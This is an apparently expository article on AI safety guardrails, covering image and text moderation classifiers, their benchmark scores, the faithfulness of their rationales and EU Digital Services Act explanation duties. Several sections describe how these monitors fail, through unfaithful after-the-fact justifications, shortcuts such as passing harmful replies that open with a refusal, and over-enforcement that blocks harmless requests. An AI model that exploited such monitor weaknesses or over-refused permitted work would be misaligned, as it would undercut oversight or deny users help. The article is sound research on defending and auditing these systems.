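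Existing safety checkers vary widely in how often they agree with human labels on generated images. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) tested three checkers on 400 such images. OpenAI's Moderation API agreed with the labels on 89.2%, the Unsafe Diffusion classifier on 73.5% and Stable Diffusion's own safety checker on 59.0%. Stable Diffusion's checker looks mainly for sexual content, a narrower policy than the human labellers applied, so the low scores are not necessarily due to the shift to generated images.

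Performance also varies with the type of harm. In the image-only tests of *SingGuard* (2026), Llama Guard 3 Vision had an F1 of 0.0025 on weapons and 0.19 on violence. The best guardrail on UnsafeBench, GuardReasoner-VL, reached 0.84. That score combines photographs and generated images, so we can't tell from it whether the guardrail does worse on one of them. UnsafeBench's generated images also predate FLUX.1-dev. A direct test would run a guardrail on the same scenes as photographs and as images from a current generator, and report recall and false-positive rates for each.

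### Using the protected model's own view of the picture

*PGuard* (2026), from Alibaba, has no separate image encoder. It reads the protected model's internal activity after that model has processed the picture and the text. For each token *t*, PGuard takes the model's values *h* at several layers and calculates a weighted average:

*x*ₜ = Σᵢ *g*ₜ,ᵢ *h*ₜ,ᵢ

The weights *g* add up to 1 and can differ from token to token, because signs of harm appear at different depths of the network. One version also keeps running averages of earlier tokens to detect risk that builds up over a reply. Small classifiers then produce scores for 29 categories of harm. PGuard reduces the output speed of a 122-billion-parameter model by only 0.8–2.3%, but it must be trained separately for each model it protects.

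On eight benchmarks of image requests, PGuard averages an F1 of 0.741 and Llama Guard 4 averages 0.474. On VLSBench, PGuard scores 0.763 and Llama Guard 4 scores 0.129. If the test used only VLSBench's own items, precision is perfect by construction, and these scores correspond to recall of about 62% and 7%.

The average also includes HoliSafe, where the request alone is often enough to judge an example, and it hides PGuard's poor F1 of 0.516 on UnsafeBench. About 38% of the UnsafeBench images in Zhu and colleagues' test are unsafe, so a guardrail that flagged every image would score about 0.55. PGuard surely raises far fewer false alarms than such a guardrail would, but it must miss many unsafe images.

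PGuard wrongly flagged only 0.11% of ordinary image requests, but the same version flagged 13.6% of harmless text requests that look dangerous. Its published tests don't measure the rate for harmless pictures that look dangerous, which could be similarly high.

### One guardrail for every kind of input

OmniGuard, by Zhu and colleagues, accepts text, images, video and audio. It applies a given policy to the input and returns a verdict, the categories violated and a written critique. Its training data contain more than 210,000 examples. For examples with images, a much larger VLM received the correct label and wrote a critique to justify it. OmniGuard learned to reproduce the verdict, categories and critique, but its critique can misdescribe the image even when the verdict is right.

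Both sizes of OmniGuard average an F1 of about 75 out of 100 on three image benchmarks, compared with 71 for LlavaGuard. The critiques add little, since training on labels alone gave 74. The main test on pairs of images and text was MM-SafetyBench, which contains only unsafe items. The accuracy that Zhu and colleagues report there is therefore the same as recall, and a guardrail that flagged everything would again get a perfect score. They include no paired test that keeps the picture the same and changes the request, but they acknowledge that public training data for mixed inputs are scarce.

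### Choosing how to help

In many of these cases, neither "safe" nor "unsafe" is a useful verdict. Suppose someone asks where the lift is and sends a picture showing flames and smoke. An ordinary answer may send them into danger, and a refusal leaves them without help. JudiAct was trained by He and colleagues to choose among four actions: allow the request, warn (help with a warning or a limit), review (ask for missing information) or refuse. It should warn the person in the fire and give evacuation advice. If they ask about a fire extinguisher with an unreadable label, it should check the type first.

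JudiAct reaches its decision in three steps:

1. It writes three short notes: what the picture and text establish, what condition governs the help, and which rule applies.
2. It reads these notes again together with the original picture, request and rules.
3. It assigns probabilities to a set of diagnostic labels, including whether the combination of picture and request is risky, and to the four actions. It then takes the most probable action.

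Part of the training uses groups of two pictures crossed with two requests, like the food table. For a group with one risky case *u*, the loss on the combination label reduces to

*L* = −ln [ exp(*d*ᵤ) / Σⱼ exp(*d*ⱼ) ]

where *d* is how strongly the model favours "risky" over "not risky" for each of the four cases. A model that ignored the request would give both spoiled-food cases the same *d*, so its loss could never fall below ln 2, or about 0.69. The only way to do better is to use both inputs. In practice this loss helped only a little, raising the score on the combination label from 49.2 to 50.5.

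JudiAct's average F1 on requests is 75.3 on a test set with the same four actions, compared with 43.8 for the model it was built from and 34.5 for Llama Guard 4. This comparison favours JudiAct because the other two models were never trained on these actions. On three public benchmarks with safe-or-unsafe labels, JudiAct averages 74.6, slightly below two of the guardrails it was compared with.

The groups of four are the hardest test. JudiAct labelled the combination correctly in all four cases for 39 of 120 groups, while the original model did so for one group. JudiAct also takes about 4.5 seconds per input, which is too slow to screen all the traffic of a busy service.

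## Do a guardrail's written rationales give its real reasons?

*When Safety Rationales Hallucinate* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a rationale that contains invented facts. A meme shows a man with a bottle of bleach, with the caption "Sir...it's time for your medicine" above him and "I hear it kills the virus" below. A guardrail trained with a method called Thyme wrote that the man was holding cough drops, described the meme as a benign political joke and passed it.

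The rationale is not grounded in the picture, which contains no cough drops. The verdict does follow from it, since a joke about cough drops would be harmless. It is harder to tell whether the rationale is faithful, meaning that it reports what produced the verdict. The guardrail may have passed the meme because it misread the bottle, or it may have judged the meme safe for other reasons and produced a description to match. The text would be the same in either case, so nobody can tell which happened by reading it.

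How much this matters depends on the auditor's job. A reviewer handling one user's complaint can check the stated facts against the message and judge independently. An engineer trying to stop a recurring mistake needs the real cause. For example, WildGuard passes many harmful replies that open with a refusal. A faithful rationale for such a verdict would mention the opening refusal, but a merely plausible one would state that the reply contains nothing harmful, so the engineer would not find the shortcut.

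### Does training on rationales improve the verdicts?

If writing a rationale helps a guardrail reach its verdict, the guardrail should perform worse without it. Na tested this on Llama 3.2 1B, a language model with 1.24 billion parameters, using 127,465 conversations from the training set of GuardReasoner, a text guardrail that reasons before giving its verdict. Each conversation comes with correct labels and a written rationale. Na trained one version of the model to write the rationale and then the verdict, and another to write only the verdict. Both versions used the same data, optimiser and number of passes over the data, and Na ran each with three random seeds.

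The version with rationales had an average F1 of 81.35 across three tasks (detecting harmful prompts, harmful replies and refusals), and the version without them had 81.42. The standard deviation between seeds was up to 0.4, so the two scores are indistinguishable.

Na's conclusion extends this finding to models with 3 billion parameters, but the evidence at that size is weaker because the two models compared differ in more than the rationale. GuardReasoner 3B scored 82.50, and LeanGuard, an encoder of a different design, scored 82.90. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) report a closer comparison as a side result in *REALGUARD*. They continued training GuardReasoner models of three sizes, either on rationales and labels or on labels alone. The table shows average F1 over the same three tasks.

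| Study | Model | With rationales | Labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Na | Llama 3.2 1B | 81.35 | 81.42 |
| Na | T5-base, 0.2B | 72.97 | 80.02 |
| Liu and colleagues | GuardReasoner 1B | 82.04 | 81.50 |
| Liu and colleagues | GuardReasoner 3B | 82.78 | 82.98 |
| Liu and colleagues | GuardReasoner 8B | 83.61 | 82.95 |

For every model except T5, the difference is below 0.7 points, and its direction varies. Na gives the T5 result little weight because that model's errors may accumulate as it generates text. The GuardReasoner models had all learned from rationales before this extra training, so the label-only versions may have kept some of the benefit.

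*A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* trains Llama 3.1 8B on each of three datasets and tests each version on all three. With the usual training loss, a model that wrote a simple rationale had a lower F1 than one that wrote none in all nine combinations of training and test data, once by 29 points. The usual loss averages over every token in the output, so when the rationale is long, the single word that gives the verdict can have little effect on the loss.

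### Does the guardrail decide first and explain afterwards?

Equal accuracy doesn't prove that the rationale has no effect, because it could correct some verdicts and make just as many wrong. Na therefore looks for more direct evidence that the verdict comes first.

Part of the argument is theoretical. The guardrail generates the rationale *R* from the input *X*, so *R* can't contain any information about the correct verdict *Y* that *X* lacks. In the notation of information theory, *I*(*Y*; *R* | *X*) = 0. Na concedes that this settles little, because a rationale could still make the verdict easier to compute, just as writing out the steps of a long division makes the answer easier to find without adding information about it.

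Na had the reasoning guardrail write several rationales for the same input and took a majority vote over the verdicts, which changed only 5.08% of them. Na also trained a linear probe on the model's internal activity at the moment of the verdict, then applied it to earlier points in the rationale. The probe's confidence that the input was harmful was about 0.67 near the start and 0.67 at the end. Na concludes that the guardrail mostly justifies a verdict it has already reached.

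That may well be right, but neither measurement rules out the alternative. Rationales sampled from one model for one input will usually make the same point. If every sample describes the input as a request for bomb-making instructions, the verdict will be "unsafe" each time, even if the verdict depends entirely on the rationale. A sharper test would insert a rationale that argues for the opposite conclusion and count how often the verdict follows it.

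The probe shows that the model has information about the verdict early on, but it doesn't show that the verdict depends on that information. A summary figure can also stay flat when individual inputs move in opposite directions. In the test by Chegini and colleagues, the harm score of one harmless prompt climbed as its rationale got longer, which suggests that at least some verdicts form during the writing.

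Na argues that the rationale overturns a wrong first verdict on at most about 5% of all inputs, but this could still be a large share of the wrong verdicts. GuardReasoner 1B misjudges about 13% of prompts in the tests by Liu and colleagues. If its first verdicts were wrong that often and the rationale changed 5% of all verdicts, it could in principle correct more than a third of the errors. The equal F1 scores are better evidence that the rationale doesn't correct that many.

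All of this evidence comes from short labelling tasks on public benchmarks. LeanGuard matched GuardReasoner 1B while reading no more than 512 tokens of each input, and a single direction in its internal representation separated harmful from harmless items with an AUROC of 0.926. Step-by-step reasoning can add little to a task that simple. Na suggests that either the benchmarks are too easy to reward reasoning or nobody has established the need for it, and doesn't choose between the two. Na expects reasoning to help with policies that take several steps to apply, rules that interact, and cases where the guardrail must look something up, but no same-model comparison in the paper covers such a policy.

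Na also grants that a readable rationale has value for an auditor even when it doesn't change the verdict, and suggests that an operator could generate one only on request. But if the verdict came first, the rationale gives the auditor an argument for the verdict without showing how the guardrail reached it. That may be enough to decide whether the verdict was right, but not to find out why the guardrail keeps getting similar cases wrong.

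### What the rationale costs at a strict threshold

At a false-positive rate of 1%, LeanGuard had a recall of 44.8% and the reasoning guardrail 10.1%. If 1% of a million messages were unsafe, both would wrongly flag 9,900 safe messages. LeanGuard would catch 4,480 unsafe ones and the reasoning guardrail 1,010, so LeanGuard's precision would be 31% and the reasoning guardrail's 9%.

Recalibrating the reasoning guardrail's scores without changing their order wouldn't close the gap, because recall at a fixed false-positive rate depends only on how the scores rank the inputs. The reasoning guardrail's scores are polarised, like those of the models that Chegini and colleagues tested with and without rationales. LeanGuard also has a different design, so the rationale may not explain the whole gap.

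Na's claim about noisy labels has less support. LeanGuard still scored 80.56 after Na flipped 30% of its training labels, but the only other model in that test was a T5 trained on labels alone, so we can't tell whether a reasoning guardrail would have done better or worse. LeanGuard also reached 81.43 with only a quarter of the training data, which suggests that an encoder can be retrained with much less data.

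### Naming a harm and passing it anyway

Some rationales don't support the verdict that follows them. *ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of mismatch. In under-enforcement, the guardrail identifies a harm in its rationale but returns "safe", which lets harmful content through. In over-enforcement, it describes a permitted use but returns "unsafe", which blocks people for no stated reason.

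To measure this, they have a language model act as a judge and give two marks from 1 to 10. Policy grounding, *S*(pg), is how correctly the rationale applies the written policy to the input. (Grounding in this sense concerns the rules as well as the facts.) Decision entailment, *S*(de), is how well the verdict follows from the rationale. The overall consistency score is a weighted average:

*S* = *λ* · *S*(pg) + (1 − *λ*) · *S*(de)

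With *λ* = 0.5, a rationale that gets 9 for applying the policy but 2 for entailment, because the verdict contradicts it, would score 5.5 overall. The judge's instructions reserve entailment marks of 1 to 3 for rationales and verdicts with opposite conclusions. The judge must also deduct two points for each type of harm the rationale misses, so the entailment mark partly measures the rationale's quality as well as whether the verdict follows from it.

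The repair has two stages. In the first, a teacher model receives the policy, an input and the correct verdict, and writes a rationale that leads to that verdict. The judge scores the rationales, the researchers discard the inconsistent ones, and the guardrail trains on the rest.

The second stage works on the guardrail's internal activity. Wang and colleagues identify the attention heads that matter most for writing the rationale and those that matter most for the verdict. They add up the average activity of each group to get one vector for the rationale and one for the verdict, and do the same for a set of highly consistent examples. If *a* is the gap between the guardrail's rationale vector and the reference, and *b* is the same gap for the verdict vector, the added training loss is

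*L* = |*a*|² + |*b*|² + *η* |*b* − *a*|²

The last term is zero when both vectors are off by the same amount in the same direction, so it penalises the guardrail for errors that differ between the part that writes the rationale and the part that gives the verdict.

The table shows results for a guardrail with 7 billion parameters. In the last row, preference training replaces the second stage. This standard method teaches a model to favour better outputs over worse ones.

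| Version | F1, prompts | F1, replies | Consistency, prompts | Consistency, replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 69.94 | 68.05 | 8.02 | 8.42 |
| Without the first stage | 75.90 | 77.85 | 9.13 | 9.30 |
| Without the second stage | 81.10 | 80.78 | 9.11 | 9.09 |
| Full ConsisGuard | 81.58 | 81.65 | 9.39 | 9.41 |
| Preference training instead | 80.69 | 80.88 | 9.65 | 9.71 |

Most of the gain in F1 comes from the filtered rationales, and the internal alignment adds less than a point. Leaving out either stage gives similar consistency scores but quite different F1, so a guardrail can be consistent without being especially accurate. Preference training produced the most consistent guardrail. Wang and colleagues argue that its consistency is superficial because the internal link between rationale and verdict stays weaker. But their method trains that link directly, so a better score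 on that measure is unsurprising.

The consistency scores are also noisy. The original model scores 8.02 on prompts in one of the paper's comparisons and 8.39 in another, with the same F1 in both. That 0.37 difference is larger than the 0.28 gain from the second stage. The researchers warn that the judge may be biased and that more human checking would help.

A perfect consistency score wouldn't show that a guardrail's rationales are faithful, because the guardrail could produce its verdict first and then write a justification to match. The training data encourage this, since the teacher model has the correct verdict before it writes the rationale. Checking consistency is still useful because an operator can catch cases where the rationale names a harm but the verdict is "safe", and send them to a person.

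### Facts that aren't in the picture

A rationale about an image can go wrong before the guardrail applies any policy. Wang, Zhao and colleagues measured this on four collections of memes: Harm-C, about COVID-19; Harm-P, about US politics; MAMI, about women; and PrideMM, about the LGBTQ+ Pride movement. Each collection has harmful-or-harmless labels and finer ones, such as the target of the harm.

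Their visual evidence score works as follows:

1. A language model separates the descriptive parts of the rationale from the opinions.
2. It splits the descriptions into single facts, such as "the man holds a bottle" or "the hat is red".
3. A vision-language model looks at the meme and answers yes or no for each fact.
4. The score is the share of facts that get a yes.

The safety attribution score measures whether the rationale gives the right reason for calling a meme harmful or harmless. A language model reads the rationale without seeing the picture and assumes that every visual fact in it is true. It looks for three errors: inventing a harm in a harmless meme (over-flagging), explaining away a harm in a harmful one (under-flagging), and flagging a harmful meme for the wrong reason (mis-attribution). The score is 1 minus the average of the three error rates.

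They compared eight methods for producing rationales with a plain prompt that asks the model to describe the meme and reason step by step. Some of the methods let the model crop or enlarge the picture. The methods often raised accuracy without improving grounding. On Harm-C with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Thyme raised accuracy by 12.5 percentage points, from 66.4% to 78.9%, while its evidence score fell by 1.9 points. U-CoT+, which turns the meme into text and then reasons over the text, raised accuracy by 5.6 points, while its evidence score fell by 9.4 points.

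The gain in accuracy probably comes from Thyme's training on labelled memes, since the plain prompt involves no training. That training can teach the model what each dataset counts as harmful without making it better at describing pictures. If so, its verdicts improved for reasons that its rationales don't mention. This would be indirect evidence against faithfulness, although nobody in the study changed a rationale to see whether the verdict would change too.

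A larger model didn't help much. With the plain prompt on Harm-C, the 7-billion-parameter model had an evidence score of 73.3 and the 32-billion one had 69.1. Errors were most common in details such as colours, counts and who is doing what to whom, which often determine whether a meme is an attack. The models largely didn't use the tools for inspecting the picture. With one zooming method, DyFo, the smaller model used a tool on only 21–28% of memes and cropped to less than 85% of the picture on only 12–15%.

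On PrideMM, Qwen3-VL 8B correctly flagged harmful memes but attributed the wrong stance to them in about 45% of the cases examined. Wang and colleagues also conclude that models report nonexistent harm more often than they miss real harm. This may partly reflect the judge's instructions, which count under-flagging only if the rationale acknowledges a harm and then dismisses it, so rationales that never mention the harm are left out.

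### Rewarding the guardrail for looking closely

Their repair, TCG-RL, uses reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn a higher reward. Before training, the original model writes a rationale for each meme without any image tools, and the researchers record its evidence score, *F*(ref). During training, the guardrail may crop, resize or rotate the picture before it answers. Its rationale then gets a score *F*, and the difference Δ = *F* − *F*(ref) determines part of the reward:

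- +*λ* if Δ is greater than a small margin *ε*
- 0 if Δ lies between −*ε* and *ε*
- −*λ* if Δ is less than −*ε*

Tool use therefore earns a reward only if the rationale becomes more accurate. The rest of the reward depends on whether the verdict and format are correct, and on the evidence score itself. Each table cell gives the results for the plain prompt, Thyme and TCG-RL, in that order, all with Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

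| Dataset | Accuracy | Visual evidence score | Safety attribution score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm-C | 66.4 / 78.9 / 78.0 | 73.3 / 71.4 / 94.5 | 80.7 / 79.9 / 82.7 |
| Harm-P | 56.9 / 65.1 / 65.3 | 76.4 / 76.2 / 97.0 | 76.6 / 72.0 / 76.8 |
| MAMI | 71.4 / 78.3 / 77.3 | 81.4 / 80.7 / 97.8 | 75.9 / 70.7 / 86.0 |
| PrideMM | 60.2 / 74.6 / 76.8 | 75.7 / 77.5 / 95.8 | 72.7 / 65.3 / 78.5 |

Evidence scores are 17 to 23 points higher than Thyme's, with little change in accuracy. Removing the reward's comparison to the tool-free rationale lowers the score on Harm-C to 81.9.

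These gains are hard to take at face value, because the guardrail was trained to raise the same score that the test reports. The score also covers only the facts that a rationale states, so a guardrail can raise it by stating fewer or vaguer ones. After the repair, for example, the guardrail flagged the bleach meme correctly and read its captions properly, but its rationale mentioned only "a political figure and a product". That description is accurate but omits the bleach. A second score for how many of the important facts appear in the rationale would reveal such omissions.

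The judge can also be wrong. In one of the paper's examples, a person couldn't read the blurred captions word for word, so the researchers accepted the model's answer that the rationale had misquoted the captions. The rise in the attribution score is more reassuring because that score wasn't part of the reward, but a language model produced it too.

### A separate model that writes the explanation

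Most verdicts never reach an auditor, so writing a rationale for every message wastes time. RealGuard, by Liu, Li and colleagues, reasons without writing text. After reading the conversation, the model feeds its internal state back in as the next input up to six times, stopping early if it assigns a probability above 0.7 to ending the reasoning. It then gives its verdicts. The 8-billion-parameter version takes 57 milliseconds per input and has an average F1 of 84.9, compared with 792 milliseconds and 84.0 for GuardReasoner 8B.

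Models trained with this wordless reasoning scored 1.2 to 2.1 points higher than models trained on labels alone. This complicates Na's conclusion, since some intermediate computation seems to help even though writing it out doesn't. Both results can hold if the benefit comes from the extra processing and not from the text.

When someone asks for an explanation, a separate 1-billion-parameter model called the audit decoder writes one in about a quarter of a second, using the conversation and the guardrail's internal states. It learned from shortened versions of GuardReasoner's rationales, and its training couldn't alter the guardrail. A language model judged 86.5% of the explanations acceptable for the 3-billion-parameter guardrail and 87.7% for the 8-billion one. People who applied the same criteria to 386 explanations agreed with the judge 94.8% of the time, compared with about 77% expected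 by chance if both accepted 87% of explanations.

The judge saw the conversation and the explanation but not the guardrail's verdict, so it could accept an explanation that supported the opposite verdict. In a related test, the judge had to infer the correct label from the explanation, and that label was compared with the reference answer, not the guardrail's verdict. An explanation can therefore do well on both tests by giving a sensible account of the conversation, even if it doesn't explain the verdict.

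In an experiment by Liu and colleagues, a separate decoder model wrote acceptable explanations 83.8% of the time when it saw only the conversation and none of the guardrail's internal states. Adding the internal states raised this rate by only 3 to 4 percentage points. With the internal states alone, the rate fell to 38% for the smaller guardrail and 59% for the larger one. Most of an explanation's quality therefore comes from the decoder's own reading of the conversation.

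In one failure, a user asked whether "digoxen" is fatal and the assistant said it is not. Digoxin is a heart drug that can kill in overdose. The guardrail rated the reply harmless, and the decoder explained that the reply gave factual information without negative implications. A hurried auditor would probably have accepted this explanation. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation's usefulness doesn't show that it reflects what caused the verdict, and that a fluent explanation can support a wrong verdict.

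### Arguing both sides before the verdict

Arbiter, the guardrail from the dual-hypothesis paper, gives the auditor more to dispute. It first writes a safe hypothesis, the strongest harmless reading of the prompt, and an unsafe hypothesis, the strongest harmful reading. It then compares them in a short deliberation, chooses one and returns its verdict. For unsafe prompts, it also lists the words that made the prompt unsafe. An auditor reviewing a blocked prompt can see the harmless reading that Arbiter considered and judge whether it should have been chosen.

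The training material also differs from ConsisGuard's. The future guardrail model writes its own hypotheses and deliberation without knowing the correct label, so it isn't defending a given answer. The developers then append the correct label as the winner, even if the deliberation favoured the other side. Such contradictions could teach the model to ignore its own reasoning. To counteract this, an extra loss term pulls the internal representation of the deliberation towards the hypothesis that matches the correct label.

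Arbiter's written reasoning doesn't fully explain its verdicts. Two people read 200 of its reasoning traces and found that the deliberation agreed with the final verdict in only about 85% of them. The deliberation reached the correct conclusion about 80% of the time, whereas the error rates on the full test set imply that the final verdict is right about 86% of the time. The verdict thus seems to be somewhat more accurate than the reasoning it is supposed to be based on, so it must also depend on something else. In some of the mismatches, the method's 40-token limit may have cut off the deliberation before it reached a conclusion.

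Arbiter's training loss averages separately over the reasoning, the label, the explanation and the formatting, and weights the reasoning a tenth as much as the label. With this loss, Arbiter had a higher F1 than the version without reasoning in eight of the nine combinations of training and test data. The developers didn't test the new loss without reasoning, so the loss may account for much of the improvement. Arbiter takes 0.66 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.07 for a guardrail that doesn't reason.

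Arbiter's list of words is the part of its output closest to a testable explanation. The list's F1 against reference annotations is between 67 and 78 when training and test data come from the same source, but this agreement shows only that the words look like good reasons. To test faithfulness, the developers delete the listed words from the prompt and measure how far the guardrail's confidence in "unsafe" falls. This test needs no language model as judge, and they report that the verdicts depend on those words.

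Deletion has its own weakness, because removing a word can make the request itself less harmful. Removing "bomb" from a request for bomb instructions would make any sensible guardrail less confident that the request is harmful, whatever explanation it had given. A fair test compares this drop in confidence with the drop from deleting other words in the same prompt. The test also covers only harmful prompts that Arbiter correctly flagged. Arbiter lists no words for prompts it considers safe, so its word lists can't explain why it missed a harmful prompt.

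## Can a verdict be explained without asking the guardrail to write a rationale?

Arbiter writes its reasoning before listing the words that made a prompt unsafe. Other methods take the explanation from the message, the guardrail's internal activity, or the arithmetic behind the score. Their usefulness depends on who reads the explanation.

### Who needs an explanation

Someone whose message was blocked wants to know which rule it broke and which part broke it, so they can reword it or appeal. The block is often a mistake, since most flagged messages can be harmless when unsafe ones are rare.

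A moderator hearing an appeal can read the message, so a summary of it is little help. They need to know which rule to check and what the guardrail may have misread. An engineer usually has to compare many verdicts to find the cause of a recurring error. A regulator needs aggregate figures, such as error rates by language or type of content, and an explanation of a single verdict gives almost no information about those.

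### What European law requires

Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a law on online intermediaries, requires companies that host content to give users a "statement of reasons". In the adopted text from the Council of the EU, the duty arises when a company removes, hides or demotes a user's content, stops payments, or suspends the service or the account, on the ground that the content is illegal or breaks the company's terms. It applies only if the company has the user's electronic contact details, and there is an exception for deceptive high-volume commercial content. The statement must include at least:

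- what the company did and, where relevant, for which countries and how long
- the facts and circumstances it relied on
- whether it used automated means to detect the content or take the decision
- the law or contract term that the content breaches, and why
- how the user can challenge the decision

Article 17 doesn't require an account of how a model works, so a template can supply most of the explanation. Suppose a marketplace removes an advert and writes: "An automated system found your advert, and we removed it throughout the EU. It breaks rule 7, on prescription medicines, because it offers 'sealed boxes of antibiotics'. You can appeal within six months." Only the rule number and the quoted phrase have to come from the guardrail.

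The duty to state the facts relied on may be harder to meet. If the guardrail reacted to the advert's layout and the software then looked for a suitable phrase to quote, the statement would sound plausible but give the wrong reason.

Other articles help moderators and regulators. Online platforms must let users complain free of charge for at least six months, and qualified staff must supervise the outcome. Intermediaries must also report on their moderation every year, including indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated tools. Small companies are generally exempt from both duties.

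Article 17 probably doesn't cover most of what a chatbot's guardrail does. It applies only to hosting services, which store information that users provide and ask them to store, so it covers a guardrail that screens posts on a site such as Reddit. But a chatbot's reply comes from the model, not the user. A prompt does come from the user, but the user wants an answer rather than storage. Article 17 more plausibly covers content that users save or publish through a chatbot, such as shared conversations. These are inferences from the definitions, and a court could read them differently.

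ChatGPT's new legal status doesn't settle the question. *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, a European Commission notice of 31 August 2026, named ChatGPT a very large online search engine. OpenAI must therefore assess and reduce systemic risks by January 2027, but Article 17 belongs to a separate set of rules for hosts. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*) link the designation to ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. They consider the status of the ordinary chat function open, but see a case for including it in the risk assessment as a "related system". Such assessments must consider content moderation and differences between languages, so a guardrail that misses most harmful messages in Tamil or Malay could concern the regulator even if no single blocked user would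 notice the problem.

### Marking the words that moved the score

The simplest method deletes each word in turn and rescores the message without it. Suppose a guardrail gives "How do I kill a Python process?" a harm score of 0.81. Without "kill" the score falls to 0.10, and without "Python" it rises to 0.90. The method marks "kill" as the main reason for the verdict, so a moderator can see the mistake at once.

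This method fails when words are redundant. If a threat contains both "kill" and "murder", deleting either one may leave the score high, so neither seems to matter. The standard tools LIME and SHAP avoid this by removing words in combination. LIME scores many copies of a prompt, each with random words missing, and fits a simple model that gives each word a weight. SHAP estimates a word's average effect across many combinations of the other words. In *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, Islam and Surdeanu (2026) ran LIME with 1,500 copies of each prompt. At about 15 milliseconds per run, 1,500 runs one after another take about 22 seconds, which is acceptable for an appeal but not for every message.

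Islam and Surdeanu's own guardrail, LEG, learns to classify each word of a prompt as safe or unsafe, as well as the whole prompt. An encoder reads the prompt, and two small heads classify the prompt and its words. The largest version has 304 million parameters and does both jobs in 15 milliseconds. In tests by Liu and colleagues, ThinkGuard, which explains its verdict after giving it, took about 1.5 seconds to write an explanation.

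Training LEG required word labels, which safety datasets lack. Islam and Surdeanu had GPT-4o-mini make them in three steps:

1. Ask why the prompt is considered safe and which words show it. Then ask why it is considered unsafe, whatever the true label is.
2. Keep the prompt's word labels only if both answers reach the correct verdict, which means that the model resisted the misleading question.
3. Label only the words that appear in both answers.

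For the prompt "Tell me how to hack into an account and steal personal data", one answer listed "hack into" and "steal personal data", and the other listed "hack", "steal personal data" and "account". The labels became "hack" and "steal personal data". About two-thirds of the prompts in Aegis2 and WildGuardMix got word labels this way, as did 86% of those in ToxicChat.

To check the labels, one person marked the unsafe words in 50 prompts from each test set. The table gives the agreement between that person and GPT-4o-mini as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It also shows how well the largest LEG's markings match each source, and how its verdicts change when the researchers mask the three words it most confidently marks as unsafe.

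| Test set | Kappa, person and GPT-4o-mini | LEG's F1 against GPT-4o-mini's labels | LEG's F1 against the person's | Verdict F1, before → after masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis2 | 0.54 | 79.6 | 66.1 | 87.8 → 37.8 |
| WildGuardMix | 0.55 | 75.8 | 58.4 | 88.0 → 77.7 |
| ToxicChat | 0.44 | 66.0 | 50.4 | 79.8 → 56.8 |

LEG agrees only moderately with the human annotator. Islam and Surdeanu attribute most of the disagreement between the annotator and GPT-4o-mini to phrase boundaries, for example when one marks "kill" and the other marks "kill someone". That is plausible, but only one person marked the prompts, so we don't know how closely two people would agree.

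Islam and Surdeanu conclude from the masking test that the explanations are faithful. The evidence is good for Aegis2 but weaker for WildGuardMix, where an F1 of 77.7 means that LEG still caught at least 63% of the unsafe prompts with its three most confidently marked words masked. The verdict must often also depend on other parts of the prompt. The paper reports no comparison with masking three other words, which is the same weakness as in Arbiter's deletion test. LEG's design doesn't guarantee faithfulness either, because the two heads share an encoder but the verdict head doesn't take the marked words as input.

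LIME and SHAP did much worse than LEG at matching GPT-4o-mini's labels, with F1 scores of 31.7 and 45.9 on Aegis2. Islam and Surdeanu take this as evidence against explaining a verdict after the fact, but the labels mark the words GPT-4o-mini chose as good reasons, while LIME and SHAP estimate which words moved the score of a classifier trained without word labels. If that classifier relied on question marks and the word "I", as the word statistics of WildGuard's training data suggest it might, an accurate tool would mark them and get a low F1 score, yet its output would be more useful to an engineer.

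Some harmful prompts, such as a request to reproduce a novel's first chapter, may also contain no unsafe words. On WildGuardMix prompts about copyright, a smaller LEG model reached an F1 of 87.3 for its verdicts but only 47.7 for marking words.

### Reading named concepts inside the model

A guardrail's internal activity can reveal patterns that no single word carries. In one approach, an engineer chooses a concept, such as an intention to hurt oneself, collects texts that express it and similar texts that don't, and trains a linear probe to tell them apart from the guardrail's activity on these texts. PGuard's classifiers for 29 categories of harm are a coarse version of this.

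Another approach, the sparse autoencoder, finds the concepts first and names them afterwards. It rewrites the model's list of internal numbers *x* as a much longer list of features *f*, nearly all of them zero, from which it can rebuild an approximation *x̂*. Training minimises

*L* = |*x* − *x̂*|² + *λ* Σ *fᵢ*

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second keeps most features at zero. A person or a language model then names each feature after reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

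If the verdict comes from a simple weighted sum of the features, the explanation is exact. Suppose a user asks how much of a sleeping pill is too much, and the features contribute as follows to the logit, the number that becomes the harm score:

| Feature | Strength | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug doses | 3.0 | 0.4 | +1.2 |
| Intention to hurt oneself | 2.0 | 1.1 | +2.2 |
| Medical work | 1.5 | −0.8 | −1.2 |
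| Constant | | | −1.0 |

The total is 1.2, which gives a harm score of 0.77. Without the self-harm feature, the total is −1.0 and the score is 0.27, so that feature decided the verdict. A moderator who learns that the user is a nurse on a night shift would know to question the self-harm feature.

The feature names are the weak point because a feature called "intention to hurt oneself" may respond to first-person messages written late at night, and a handful of example texts might not reveal the difference. Probes also readily learn accidental cues, as the tests on held-out datasets showed. The autoencoder's reconstruction is imperfect too, and what it leaves out can still affect the original guardrail's verdict. If the verdict doesn't come directly from the features, an active feature shows only that the information is present. The engineer must switch the feature off and run the guardrail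 again to see whether it affects the verdict.

Engineers can still use a model's internal activity without naming what it represents, as Feng and colleagues did when they switched off the components behind the refusal shortcut. But such a repair doesn't explain to blocked users why they were blocked.

### Combining category scores through rules

Kang and Li (2024), in *R²-Guard*, make the last step of the decision readable. Existing classifiers give a message a probability for each category of harm and for "unsafe" overall. People write logical rules that connect them, such as "self-harm instructions imply self-harm" and "self-harm implies unsafe", and each rule has a weight *w*. The software lists every combination of true and false for all the labels and gives each combination the value

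*F* = (product of the classifiers' probabilities) × exp(sum of the weights of the rules it obeys)

The final harm score is the total value of the combinations in which "unsafe" is true, divided by the total value of all combinations. For example, a message might have a probability of 0.8 for self-harm and 0.4 for unsafe, with one rule, "self-harm implies unsafe", that has a weight of 2.

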